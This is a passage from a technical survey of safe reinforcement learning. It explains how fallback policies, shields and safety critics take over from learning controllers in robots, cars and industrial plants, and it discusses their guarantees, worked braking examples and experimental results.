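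An unfamiliar state may also be so dangerous that the base policy takes over too late. García and Fernández criticize their own method for this in their 2019 paper, noting that if the helicopter is already about to crash when it enters an unknown state, calling the base policy only postpones the crash. Their revised method, PR-SRL, replaces the yes-or-no test with a risk that grows with distance from the known states, so the base policy becomes more likely to act before the agent reaches the limit. They report that PR-SRL avoided all failures in the helicopter and business tasks without lowering the final policy's performance.

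### Learning from recordings alone

Papadopoulos and Vouros put the same assumption to a harder test, because their learner has no base policy to call. It sees the reward but never the cost, and all it knows about safety comes from 40 human demonstrations of each task. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier φ(s) to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. It then blends the task reward with a penalty for unfamiliarity:

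R = φ(s) × r(s,a) + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s).

The learner gets the ordinary reward when φ is close to 1, but when φ is 0.01 it gets almost none of that reward and incurs a penalty of about 4.6. SafeQIL also discourages high value estimates in unfamiliar states by using the value at a matched demonstrated state as a ceiling.

They tested it on four simulated navigation and pushing tasks. The human demonstrators had zero safety cost on all four. SAC, a standard algorithm that ignores safety, is the baseline for how much cost an unrestricted learner accumulates.

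| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | SAC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.39 | 5.27 | 34.22 | 49.15 |
| Drive in a circle | 24.28 | 27.06 | 29.28 | 392.20 |
| Press buttons | 14.11 | −3.81 | 70.11 | 299.27 |
| Push a box | 7.46 | −0.62 | 57.20 | 245.36 |

SafeQIL is much safer than SAC but much less safe than the people it learned from. Its reward exceeded theirs only on the circle task. Judged as an improvement on a safe base policy, it failed on all four tasks, since the cost rose from zero each time. The demonstrations contain no accidents, so the classifier can learn only what is usual. It is also unclear how much the ceiling on values contributes. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the goal task, the average cost fell from 34.22 to 29.02, though the results varied much more between runs.

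A demonstration can be more useful if the robot can return to it. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms to plug in connectors, hang up objects and open a drawer, using one demonstration per task. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces a human supervisor with two rules for intervening.

One rule keeps the arm near the demonstrated path, which avoids obstacles because the demonstrator did. At each step, the system finds the point nearest the arm on a stretch of the path that shifts forward over time. If that point is ahead of the arm and more than 2 centimetres away, a motion planner brings the arm to within half a centimetre of it.

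The other rule applies when the arm is stuck, meaning it has made almost no progress in 20 steps near the point of contact. The planner then moves the arm back to a safe point on the path, and the robot replays the recorded motion from there. For example, if a plug jams beside its socket, the arm pulls it back and inserts it the way the demonstrator did. Both rules switch off permanently once the learner succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

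After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the learner succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on every task, with no interventions. The same learning system without these rules succeeded in at most 20 out of 50 attempts, given 20 demonstrations and the same training time. The learner also learned to complete the plug task in 54 steps from a deliberately imperfect demonstration that took 99.

The rule that pulls the arm towards the path was not always safe on its own. When Liu and colleagues kept it but removed the replay, the system did worse than with no interventions, because the pull could bring the arm close to getting stuck. They also note that one recording is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways. They measured success rates and training times but did not count collisions or damage, so the evidence that AutoSERL learns quickly is stronger than the evidence that it learns safely.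 The main tests always began from the same position, though in a further test the method coped with a plug that started up to 3 centimetres off.

### When the base policy breaks the new rules

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator's behaviour is safe for the task at hand. A policy from an earlier task may not be. A driver used to one car may brake too hard in another, and a traffic controller built for throughput may keep some drivers waiting longer than a new rule allows. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, designed an algorithm called SPACE for such cases. It needs a measured cost and a budget *d*, and it updates the learner in three steps:

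1. Change the policy slightly to earn more reward.
2. If the result is too far from the base policy, move it to the nearest policy within a distance *h*.
3. If the result would exceed the cost budget, move it to the nearest policy that would not.

The cost step comes last, so it overrides the pull towards the base policy. The distance *h* starts small, which makes the learner follow the base policy closely at first. Whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the last update, *h* grows:

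h ← h + v × (C(π) − d)², where *v* is a positive constant.

The further the policy is from the cost limit, the further it is allowed to move from the base policy. Without this, if every policy near the base policy exceeded the cost limit, no policy could both stay near the base policy and meet the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robots, two traffic problems and a racing game. In the game, the car may brake at most five times, and the base policy came from recordings of a human player whose driving earned only about 5 points. SPACE still learned to drive well while staying within the limit. Across the five tasks, it earned 40% more reward than the competing methods on average, with a tenth of the violations. In one of the robot tasks, the version with a growing *h* earned 2.3 times as much reward as the version with a fixed *h*.

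The algorithm cuts violations to a tenth but does not eliminate them. Each step relies on approximations that hold only for small changes. The convergence proof covers a simplified problem and shows that the algorithm eventually settles where no small permitted change would help much, but it does not limit the harm done before then. Yang and colleagues add that *h* may never grow large enough to allow the best policy.

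SPACE also uses the base policy differently from PI-SRL. In SPACE, the base policy influences how the learner changes between episodes but never takes control during one, even if the learner gets into trouble. This makes sense when the base policy breaks the rules, since giving it control could cause a violation, but it gives up the protection that a takeover can provide when the base policy is safe.

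## Deciding when the base policy takes over

How early the base policy must take over depends on what the learner may do before the next check.

### The last safe moment to brake

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry, and the base policy brakes at 5 m/s². A car that brakes at *b* from speed *v* stops after v²/(2b) metres, which here is 40 m. It might seem that the learner can keep control until the lorry is 40 m away. But the takeover rule runs only every half-second, and the learner may accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The car would then cover

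20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 21²/10 = 44.1 m to stop. The rule must therefore fire at any distance below 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m.

At 50 m from the lorry, the base policy could still stop the car with 10 m to spare. If the learner accelerates for half a second first, the car hits the lorry at about 6.6 m/s, even if the base policy then brakes immediately.

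The distance at which the base policy must take over also depends on the action the learner proposes. It is 50 m if the learner proposes to coast and about 46 m if it proposes to brake gently at 2 m/s². A rule based only on the state must allow for the worst action, so it always uses 54.35 m.

### Recoverable states and the argument by induction

A state is recoverable if the base policy can take over there and still avoid harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a definition that a computer can check. The base policy must bring the system, within N steps and through safe states only, to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. For the car, that state is standing still in front of the lorry.

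The rule simulates the learner's proposed action for one step and asks whether the resulting state is recoverable. If so, the learner acts, and otherwise the base policy does. Bastani proves by induction that this keeps the system safe for ever:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the learner acts, the next state is recoverable, because the rule has just checked it.
3. If the base policy acts, the next state is also recoverable, because it lies on the safe path that made the current state recoverable.
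4. So every state is recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

Like the earlier limit on added cost, the proof holds for any learner, but it depends on an accurate model, a base policy that behaves as simulated, and a check that finishes in time. Bastani's proof also assumes a deterministic system.

Hans and colleagues drew similar distinctions in 2008. They call a step "fatal" if its reward falls below a danger limit. A state is "supercritical" if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal step, and "critical" if the agent can still avoid one but some action would make that impossible. At 20 m/s, the car is in a supercritical state 30 m from the lorry, a critical state at 50 m and a safe state at 100 m.

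The current reward can be high even in a supercritical state. In the simulated gas turbine, more fuel gives more power but also causes a humming that can damage the machine. The controller can change the fuel level by 0.05 per step, and the humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, the reward is about 3.2, far above the danger limit of −1. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows almost tenfold before the fuel level is down to 0.5, and the reward falls to about −2.8. A rule based only on the current reward would therefore switch to the base policy much too late.

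### A region, a critic or a look-ahead

Daneshmand and colleagues count a legged robot as inside their hand-drawn region if it is within a set radius of a normal standing posture. Such a rule needs no model or record of failures, but the designer has to choose a distance measure and a radius for each robot. If the boundary ignores speed, a line 54.35 m from the lorry is right for a car at 20 m/s but too close for one at 30 m/s, which needs 90 m just to brake. García and Fernández define the same kind of region by distance to known cases, so it is drawn from data instead of by hand.

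A safety critic triggers a takeover when its estimate of future harm exceeds a threshold. It needs no model of the system and can work from camera images, but it has to learn from failures, and it can be wrong in states unlike those it learned from. One variant, from Wagener and colleagues, compares the learner's action with the base policy's, and another, from Wendl and colleagues, keeps a running total of cost.

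For each action the controller tries, Hans and colleagues record the lowest reward that follows once the backup policy takes over, and they fit a critic to these records. They use the minimum because an ordinary critic adds rewards up, and the total could be high despite a disaster if large gains followed. They tested two backup policies on the turbine: a fixed rule that raises the fuel level up to 0.4 and lowers it above that, and a policy learned from 324 steps of a teacher's control. Neither experiment crossed the danger limit. The learned policy was less safe, so actions were rejected sooner and the controller explored less of the turbine's range. Both experiments still gathered enough data to compute a policy with the best possible average reward.

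The look-ahead check simulates the learner's next action followed by the base policy. It is supported by a proof and doesn't need failures to learn from, but it requires a model and takes time at every step. Bastani's check simulates up to 100 steps of the base policy for each real step. If it runs out of time, it can treat the state as not recoverable, so a slow computer causes extra takeovers rather than accidents.

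### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which is meant to let factories upgrade their control software without a shutdown. A trusted safety controller runs beside the new controller and takes over if the new one drives the plant out of its permitted states. The paper gives the example of a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped the whole process. Sha and his colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, where new code could improve the balancing but not make it worse, and they invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control program.

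In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that the system rejects a command from the complex controller only if it might take the plant outside the range that the simple controller can handle. Nobody has to judge whether the command is correct. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller designed for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, by then in use for over 25 years. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range in which the secondary one could keep it stable.

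In the original Simplex design, the base policy kept control until someone switched the other controller back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the other controller, a neural network, take over again automatically. Its simulated rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. At full speed the rover needs 0.2 m to brake, and another 0.01 m allows for obstacles that jut into the gaps between sensors. The base policy therefore takes over if the network's next action would leave the rover moving at full speed within 0.41 m of an obstacle.

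The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can travel in five steps, and it stops the two controllers from swapping control at every step. Phan and colleagues note that this second threshold does not affect safety, because the first check still applies to every action. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the base policy took over in 456.

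The other main case was a simulated artificial pancreas, where the base policy can do very little. If the controller gives too much insulin, it can't be removed, and the safest remaining action is to switch off the pump. A state is therefore recoverable only if blood sugar would stay above the danger level with the pump off from then on. The base policy may have to take over while the current reading is still normal, because the insulin already given will keep lowering blood sugar.

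### Swapping the policy or changing one action

Simplex replaces the whole controller for a while. Bastani's model predictive shielding also switches to the base policy, but it repeats the check at every step and returns control as soon as the learner's next action passes, so a running robot that slows down under the base policy doesn't have to stop completely before the learner takes over again.

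Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole upright. He trained the learner on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, it was safe even without the shield and travelled further than with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded learner spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one was never in one. He also tried a base policy that could balance the pole but couldn't bring it back from a lean. The cart stayed safe but hardly moved, because so few states were recoverable. A base policy that can recover from more states gives the learner more freedom, even if it is no better at the task.

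A predictive safety filter makes a smaller correction than switching to the base policy. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a data-driven model to plan ahead from the learner's action, and modifies the action only if it is unsafe. At 52 m from the lorry, accelerating at 2 m/s² is too dangerous, and a rule that switches policies would brake at 5 m/s². A filter could instead reduce the acceleration to 0.93 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.

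Formal shields also alter single actions. Designers write a safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the robot never enters this zone", and use a model to work out which actions are allowed in each state. The shield then either removes the forbidden actions before the learner chooses or replaces a forbidden choice afterwards. Phan and colleagues note that this works for systems with finitely many states and actions, so continuous systems have to be simplified first.

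| Method | Test | If the action or state fails |
|---|---|---|
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Is the state inside a hand-drawn region? | Swaps the policy until the robot is back inside |
| Hans and colleagues | Is the lowest reward to come above the limit? | Swaps the policy until the plant is in a known safe area |
| Simplex | Would the next state be recoverable? | Swaps the policy, originally until someone restores the other |
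| Neural Simplex | Would the next state be recoverable? | Swaps the policy until there is a margin to spare |
| Model predictive shielding | Would the next state be recoverable? | Swaps the policy, then checks again at the next step |
| Predictive safety filter | Does a safe plan begin with this action? | Alters the action |
| Formal shield | Does the specification allow this action? | Removes or replaces the action |

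Some switching schemes guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, but not that it stays safe. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a trained policy's own value estimates to switch between that policy and a fallback that is certain to reach a goal. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, the combined policy is also certain to reach it. But the method doesn't detect or prevent dangerous states on the way, so a car that always reaches its garage could still scrape the wall.

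### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train almost everything from data: the learner, the recovery policy and the safety critic that chooses between them. The critic estimates the discounted chance of a violation, such as a collision, after action *a* in state *s*:

Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[ Q_risk(s′,a′) ].

Here *c* is 1 if state *s* is itself a violation and 0 otherwise. The action a′ comes from the combined policy, so the critic predicts what will happen if the combined policy continues to act, not what would happen if the recovery policy kept control. If Q_risk for the learner's action is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy acts for that step. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low Q_risk, and in one version it also uses a learned model to plan several steps ahead.

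The discount strongly affects when the rule fires. On one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and ε to 0.3. A collision certain to happen in five steps then has a value of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and triggers a takeover. One certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.26 and does not. The same settings permit an action with a 37% chance of a collision on the very next step, provided no later risk adds to it. The threshold therefore limits the discounted probability of a collision rather than the probability itself. Raising γ_risk triggers takeovers earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the critic barely distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones.

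Before the learner starts, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded failures. To collect them, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the simulated agent or the real robot at the nearest obstacle, or added noise as a gripper approached some blocks. The recordings for the real robot had 6,000 steps, 649 of which were violations. Although these failures happen under controlled conditions, the approach doesn't suit a machine for which even one failure is unacceptable.

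During training, the learner proposes an action, but the recovery policy may carry out a different one. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the result under the proposed action, so the learner finds out that heading for the wall gets it turned back. When they stored the result under the action carried out instead, the learner rarely completed the task.

The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five methods that build safety into the learner's own training and one that ignores safety. Three of the six simulated tasks were navigation with known coordinates, and a fourth was a maze seen through a camera. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of these another arm moved through the workspace. Each method's score was (successes + 1) / (violations + 1). Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the block tasks,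 the version of Recovery RL that plans ahead did much better than the version that doesn't.

The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used for research. It had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, guided only by low-resolution camera images. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored three times as high as the better of the two alternatives.

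The score's weakness is that 999 successes with 99 violations count the same as 99 successes with 9 violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues also report successes and violations separately. Recovery RL usually succeeded about as often as the best alternative and had fewer violations, though with the moving arm it succeeded less often than the best alternative. These results do not show an improvement on a base policy.

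### Stopping instead of handing over

A rule can also end the episode. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) does this when the learner leaves the set of states that an expert usually visits. The method needs only recordings of the expert's states, such as videos, not its actions. It uses the recordings to estimate h(s), the chance that the expert visits state *s* at least once in an episode, and removes the states with the lowest estimates.

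If they remove only states that the expert never visits, the best policy in the reduced world is at least as good as the expert. If they remove others too, its return can be lower than the expert's by at most

H × (the sum of h(s) over the removed states),

where H is the number of steps in an episode and each step earns between 0 and 1. With 100 steps and a sum of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

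The estimates add error, and the proven bound on that error is very loose. By that bound, keeping the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence in a problem with 64 states would take about 1.5 million demonstrations. In practice, Ainsworth and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations and the quality of the expert made little difference. In a simulated walk across a slippery frozen lake, learners with emergency stops needed far less experience to find a good route than learners without them.

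Ainsworth and colleagues use emergency stops to speed up learning. The stops make training safer only if stopping is itself safe, which may be true of a slow robot in a cluttered room but not of a quadcopter in the air. They also prevent the learner from discovering behaviour that the recordings don't show. If every recording shows the parking car taking the long way round the obstacle, the stop would end each attempt at the shorter route. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using the stops at first and then continuing training in the full environment, which brings back the risks that the stops removed.

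### Two safe policies that crash together

For example, a robot might be moving at 1 m/s towards a post 10 m ahead. It must be at least 1 m to one side when it gets there, and it can move sideways at 0.25 m/s. The learner always passes on the left and the base policy always on the right. Each needs four of the ten seconds available, so each is safe alone. If control alternates between them every second, the robot moves left and right by the same amount and hits the post.

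Any rule that relies on both policies having good safety records can produce this crash, because those records, though accurate, come from runs in which one policy had control throughout. A look-ahead check prevents the crash by testing whether the base policy could still get the robot clear of the post from the next state. After the learner has steered left for three seconds, the robot is 0.75 m to the left, and the base policy needs all seven remaining seconds to get clear on the right. The check therefore blocks any further step to the left, and the base policy keeps control until the robot has passed the post.

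The result is safe but absurd, because one more second of the learner's control would have taken the robot safely past the post on the left. The check rules this out because even from there, this base policy would steer back across the post's path. If the base policy passed the post on the nearer side, the check would let the learner finish.

The base policy can also switch plans before finishing one. Suppose it computes a new escape at each takeover, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Each escape would work if the robot followed it to the end, but a few steps of each may not. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) addresses this by storing the plan. While the base policy has control, it follows the stored plan as long as the next state is still recoverable, and otherwise computes a new one.

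Alternation can also leave a system safe but stuck. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that most shields intervene only when the learner is about to do something unsafe. A robot may then endlessly step towards an obstacle and get pushed back.

### Shields that plan further ahead

Jin and colleagues make their shield intervene earlier by checking whether the learner's policy would stay safe for the next N steps, not only the next one. If it would not, the method copies the learner's value estimates for the states within reach and simulates many moves from there with the shield switched on. The simulation lowers the estimated value of routes on which the shield would keep intervening, and the robot then picks its action from the updated estimates. The shield still checks that action, so a poor simulation can reduce reward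 but not safety.

In small grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path without retraining, even after an obstacle had moved. Jin and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a safe fallback and a way to verify actions. Their argument that the estimates approach the best safe ones also requires a complete model and an environment that doesn't change during the run.

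Other planners improve the replacement action itself. According to Malaniya and colleagues, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a local planner to look for a safe action that also advances the task, whereas ordinary model predictive shielding would fall back on an action such as braking.

The learner also has more freedom when it has more ways to recover. At 35 m from the lorry, the car can no longer stop in time, but it might still avoid the lorry by swerving. The framework in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several backup policies and trains an additional one by reinforcement learning to enlarge the region known to be safe. The system may enter a state if any backup policy could keep it safe from there. It then has to follow that policy, because combining part of a swerve with part of a stop may not avoid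 the lorry.

### Late takeovers and wrong models

The braking calculation assumes that the brakes respond as soon as the rule fires. In the version of Simplex that runs on three computers, one leads and the other two monitor it. Sha and colleagues prove that the monitors replace a faulty leader within two sampling periods after the fault becomes detectable. With the same limit and a half-second period, the learner could keep accelerating the car for one second. The car would cover 21 m, reach 22 m/s and need another 48.4 m to stop, so the rule would have to fire at 69.4 m instead of 54.35 m.

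A wrong model has a similar effect. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If a check finds the car just over 54.35 m from the lorry, the rule lets the learner accelerate once more, which leaves the base policy 44.1 m to stop. The car hits the lorry at 9.4 m/s, because the induction holds only for a car with stronger braking.

Predictive safety filters have the same weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small departures from the model can make a filter fail by leaving no plan that satisfies its constraints. They add a second planning problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution. Following its solutions steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

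Another remedy is to include the model's uncertainty in the check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that predicts a range of outcomes as well as the most likely one. A state counts as recoverable if the base policy can bring the system back to a known safe set with high probability. In a cart-and-pole example, the check follows a 99.99% confidence region instead of a single path. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, but it is more useful for a real machine than a certain one that requires a perfect model. Checking every step takes up most of the training time.

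### When the fallback or the critic is out of its depth

A recovery policy can fail even if it takes over when the designer intended. On the simulated four-legged Ant robot, 8.7% of the recoveries in Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. A hand-drawn region can't be used to predict these failures because it doesn't reflect what the recovery policy can do. To address this, Bastani trains the recovery policy in the states where it will be needed. He runs the learner for a random number of steps and, if the state it reaches is safe, trains the recovery policy to bring the system to rest from there. Those states change as the learner changes, so the recovery policy may need more training.

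With a safety critic, it helps to know whether accidents happen because the takeover never came or because it didn't work. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was already acting when a violation occurred:

| Task | Recovery policy without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
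| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Real robot | 0% | not tested |

In the ordinary maze and the simpler block task, the critic detected the danger before nearly every violation, but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. The recovery policy may have taken over too late, since these figures count late warnings as its failures. On the real robot, every violation occurred because the critic missed the danger and the recovery policy never took over, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them.

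A critic may miss dangers because it has seen too few failures. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident, 300 trials will show no accident about 5% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 trials to make an accident-free record that unlikely. The better a takeover rule works, the fewer new failures the critic has to learn from. Recovery RL first trains the critic on recorded failures, then adds new experience to that data. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that leaving out the initial training hurt performance much more than leaving out the later updates.

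On the simpler block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, and performance fell clearly with fewer. The full recording for that task had 363 violating states in 20,000 steps, so a 1,000-step sample with the same proportion would contain only about 18. But the real robot's critic was trained on 649 violating states and still failed to predict the accidents that occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend recordings that violate the constraints in many different ways, but all the robot's recordings came from guiding the tip towards the nearest obstacle.

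## Training on episodes in which both policies acted

When the base policy takes over and prevents an accident, the learner can wrongly learn that its own earlier actions were good. Suppose the car is 60 m from the lorry when the learner accelerates for half a second. At the next check, the base policy takes over, brakes, and stops the car 5.65 m short of the lorry. The episode ends well, even though the learner's acceleration only made things worse.

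A standard learning algorithm assumes that the learner chose every action in its data. If the base policy brakes and the data record this as the learner's choice, the learner gets credit for a skill it may not have. Treating the base policy as part of the environment instead teaches the learner that accelerating towards a lorry is harmless, which is true only while the base policy is there to stop the car in time.

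What the learner should learn from such an episode therefore depends on whether the base policy will still run after training. A learner that will drive alone, as in SAILR (2021), has to learn that accelerating was a mistake. If the base policy will stay in place, as in SafeExplorer (2026), the learner can rely on it to brake and needs to learn only how much reward it loses by stopping.

### SAILR's takeover rule

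In SAILR, the expected cost is the discounted probability of failure, and no reward follows a failure. Q̄(s,a) estimates that probability if the learner takes action *a* and the base policy chooses every later action. Q̄(s,μ) is the estimate if the base policy chooses the first action too. The base policy takes over if

Q̄(s,a) − Q̄(s,μ) > η.

Wagener and colleagues compare the action with the base policy because an absolute limit on risk, such as the one in Recovery RL, can make a crash more likely. Suppose the base policy would crash 40% of the time from the car's current state, and the learner proposes a swerve with a 35% risk. An absolute limit of 30% would block the swerve and give control to the base policy, which is more likely to crash. SAILR's rule allows the swerve. If the base policy is certain to crash, the rule blocks nothing, so the learner can look for a way to avoid the crash.

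The comparison also guarantees the learner at least one permitted action in every state, whereas an absolute limit can block them all. The action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the base policy's average choice, so the rule never blocks it.

The estimate Q̄ may be too high, but it should not be too low. Wagener and colleagues require, for every safe state and every action,

Q̄(s,a) + σ ≥ c(s,a) + γE[ Q̄(s′,μ) ],

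where σ measures how far the estimate falls short of what its own forecast for the next state implies. The true cost of the base policy satisfies this with σ = 0. A designer with several base policies can use the lowest of their estimates in each state, and let the fallback choose the action with the lowest estimate. A designer with a model can also plan *k* steps ahead, which reduces σ to γᵏσ. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 steps of planning to halve the shortfall.

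### Ending the learner's episode at a takeover

SAILR trains the learner on a substitute problem that is identical to the real one until the learner proposes a blocked action. The learner then receives a reward of −1 and its episode ends. In the real world, the base policy takes control and guides the system to safety, but none of that enters the learner's data, so the learner gets no credit for the rescue.

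Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so proposing a blocked action, which scores −1, is worse than an actual accident, after which the reward is zero. Most of the penalty is usually the lost future reward. A learner that earns 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 can expect about 50 more points, and it loses those as well as the 1. The −1 matters most when little future reward remains.

The substitute problem has no separate cost limit, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. The best policy for this problem never proposes a blocked action, since a permitted one is always available and leads to rewards of zero or more. This would no longer hold if the rule could block every action in some state. The best policy would then choose a route that earns 30 points before reaching such a state over a harmless route worth 20, even though the first route leads to a takeover.

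### The two halves of the guarantee

Suppose the trained learner's return in the substitute problem is within ε of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove two limits for that learner in the real problem, with the override removed:

C(π) ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1−γ) + ε

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ 2/(1−γ) × P(π\*) + ε

Here Q̄(start, μ) is the base policy's estimated cost from the starting states, π\* is any policy we compare with the learner, and P(π\*) is the discounted probability that the rule would block π\* at some point.

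The terms before ε in the cost limit account for the combined policy and follow from the performance difference lemma. The ε accounts for removing the override. Each blocked proposal scores −1 where a permitted action would have scored at least zero, so a learner within ε of the best makes such proposals with a discounted probability of at most ε. Until it makes one, it behaves exactly as the combined policy does.

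This half of the guarantee is useful only if ε is small. At γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 100, so a learner within 1% of that maximum may have an ε of 1. The guarantee then allows an extra failure probability of up to 1, which excludes nothing. Keeping the extra risk at 1% requires an ε of 0.01. Changing the penalty from −1 to −100 relaxes this requirement by reducing the last term of the cost limit to ε/100.

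The second limit includes the loss from good behaviour that the rule would have blocked. The factor 2/(1−γ) rounds up 1 + 1/(1−γ), which is 101 at γ = 0.99. If the rule would stop the best policy with 5% probability, the learner may end up about 5 points short of it, out of a possible 100. Raising the penalty to −100 would double that shortfall.

More training does not reduce this loss, because the learner never collects data from beyond a blocked action. Suppose the parking car's shorter route passes through positions from which the base policy would steer into the obstacle. The rule blocks the turn every time, so even a perfectly trained learner takes the longer route. Better estimates remove only mistaken blocks, but a safer base policy can remove blocks where the current one really would crash. Wagener and colleagues prove that, among the rules that offer the greatest possible safety,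 the one built on the safest possible policy leaves the learner the most room to explore.

The comparison policy can also be the base policy. If the base policy is deterministic, its action has an advantage of zero, so the rule never blocks it and P(μ) = 0. The learner's return without any override is then at most ε below the base policy's. But no one can measure ε without knowing the best possible return, and a neural network may stop improving well before reaching it.

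The theorem also assumes that the learner can take the same actions as the base policy. If the base policy is an emergency stop that only the override can trigger, the designer has to check separately that the learner always has a permitted action.

### SAILR in simulation

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, with PPO as the learning algorithm. A point-shaped robot earned reward for following a circular path at high speed but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. Its base policy only braked. A half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, earned reward for forward speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights.

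The experiments compared SAILR with three methods that limit the expected cost, using ten runs per method for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah. On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations during training than the other methods. When run without the override after training, they were also safer and earned more reward. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations and earned about as much reward as CPO, the constrained algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. Some of the safety came from a cost that rose as the robot approached the unsafe region, before any violation.

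The half-cheetah experiments also show that a learner can come to depend on the override. One version of the override used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation in training, but the trained learner was consistently unsafe without it. The absence of violations under an override is therefore not evidence that the learner has become safe. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states without a permitted action. Versions that looked several steps ahead produced learners that were safe on their own.

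### SafeExplorer counts only the learner's steps

Because the recovery policy stays in use, Daneshmand and colleagues train the learner to maximize the return of the combined policy. Their algorithm modifies PPO, a policy-gradient method. Such methods run the policy, then change its parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

The probability of a whole episode is a product of several factors: the starting state, the learner's probability for each of its actions, the recovery policy's probability for each of its own, and the probability of each resulting state. Changing the learner's parameters changes only the learner's factors. The direction of steepest improvement is therefore

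∇J(π′) = E[ R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where the sum covers only the steps on which the learner acted, and R is the discounted return of the entire episode. In the example of the car, the braking adds no term to the sum, so the learner gets no credit for it. The acceleration does add a term, and R includes everything that happened after it, braking included.

The formula holds only if the takeover rule depends on the state alone. SAILR's rule also depends on the proposed action, so the chance of a takeover changes with the learner's parameters, and the derivation no longer holds. SAILR's substitute problem ends each episode at the takeover, so the learner never trains on the base policy's actions, although Daneshmand and colleagues write that SAILR trains on mixed episodes without correcting for them.

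### Why importance weighting fails

The usual way to learn from another policy's actions is importance weighting. Each action's weight is π(a|s)/μ(a|s), the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the other policy's. If the learner would choose an action 1% of the time and the other policy 10% of the time, the action gets a weight of one-tenth.

A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so the learner's policy is a probability density over a range of commands. A deterministic recovery policy puts all its probability on a single command and has no density, so the ratio is undefined and capping large ratios doesn't help. Many recovery policies are deterministic, including planners and trained networks that always output their highest-scoring action.

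When the recovery policy acts partly at random, the ratio exists but works badly. Daneshmand and colleagues found that it made the gradient estimate vary up to 13 orders of magnitude more, because the recovery policy acts so differently from the learner. It also adds terms for steps the learner doesn't control, so training optimizes something other than the combined policy's return. With ratios capped at 10, the final reward on the Ant robot was 793, compared with 1,325 when only the learner's steps counted. The final reward was 7% lower on Go1, a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot, and there was no clear difference on HalfCheetah.

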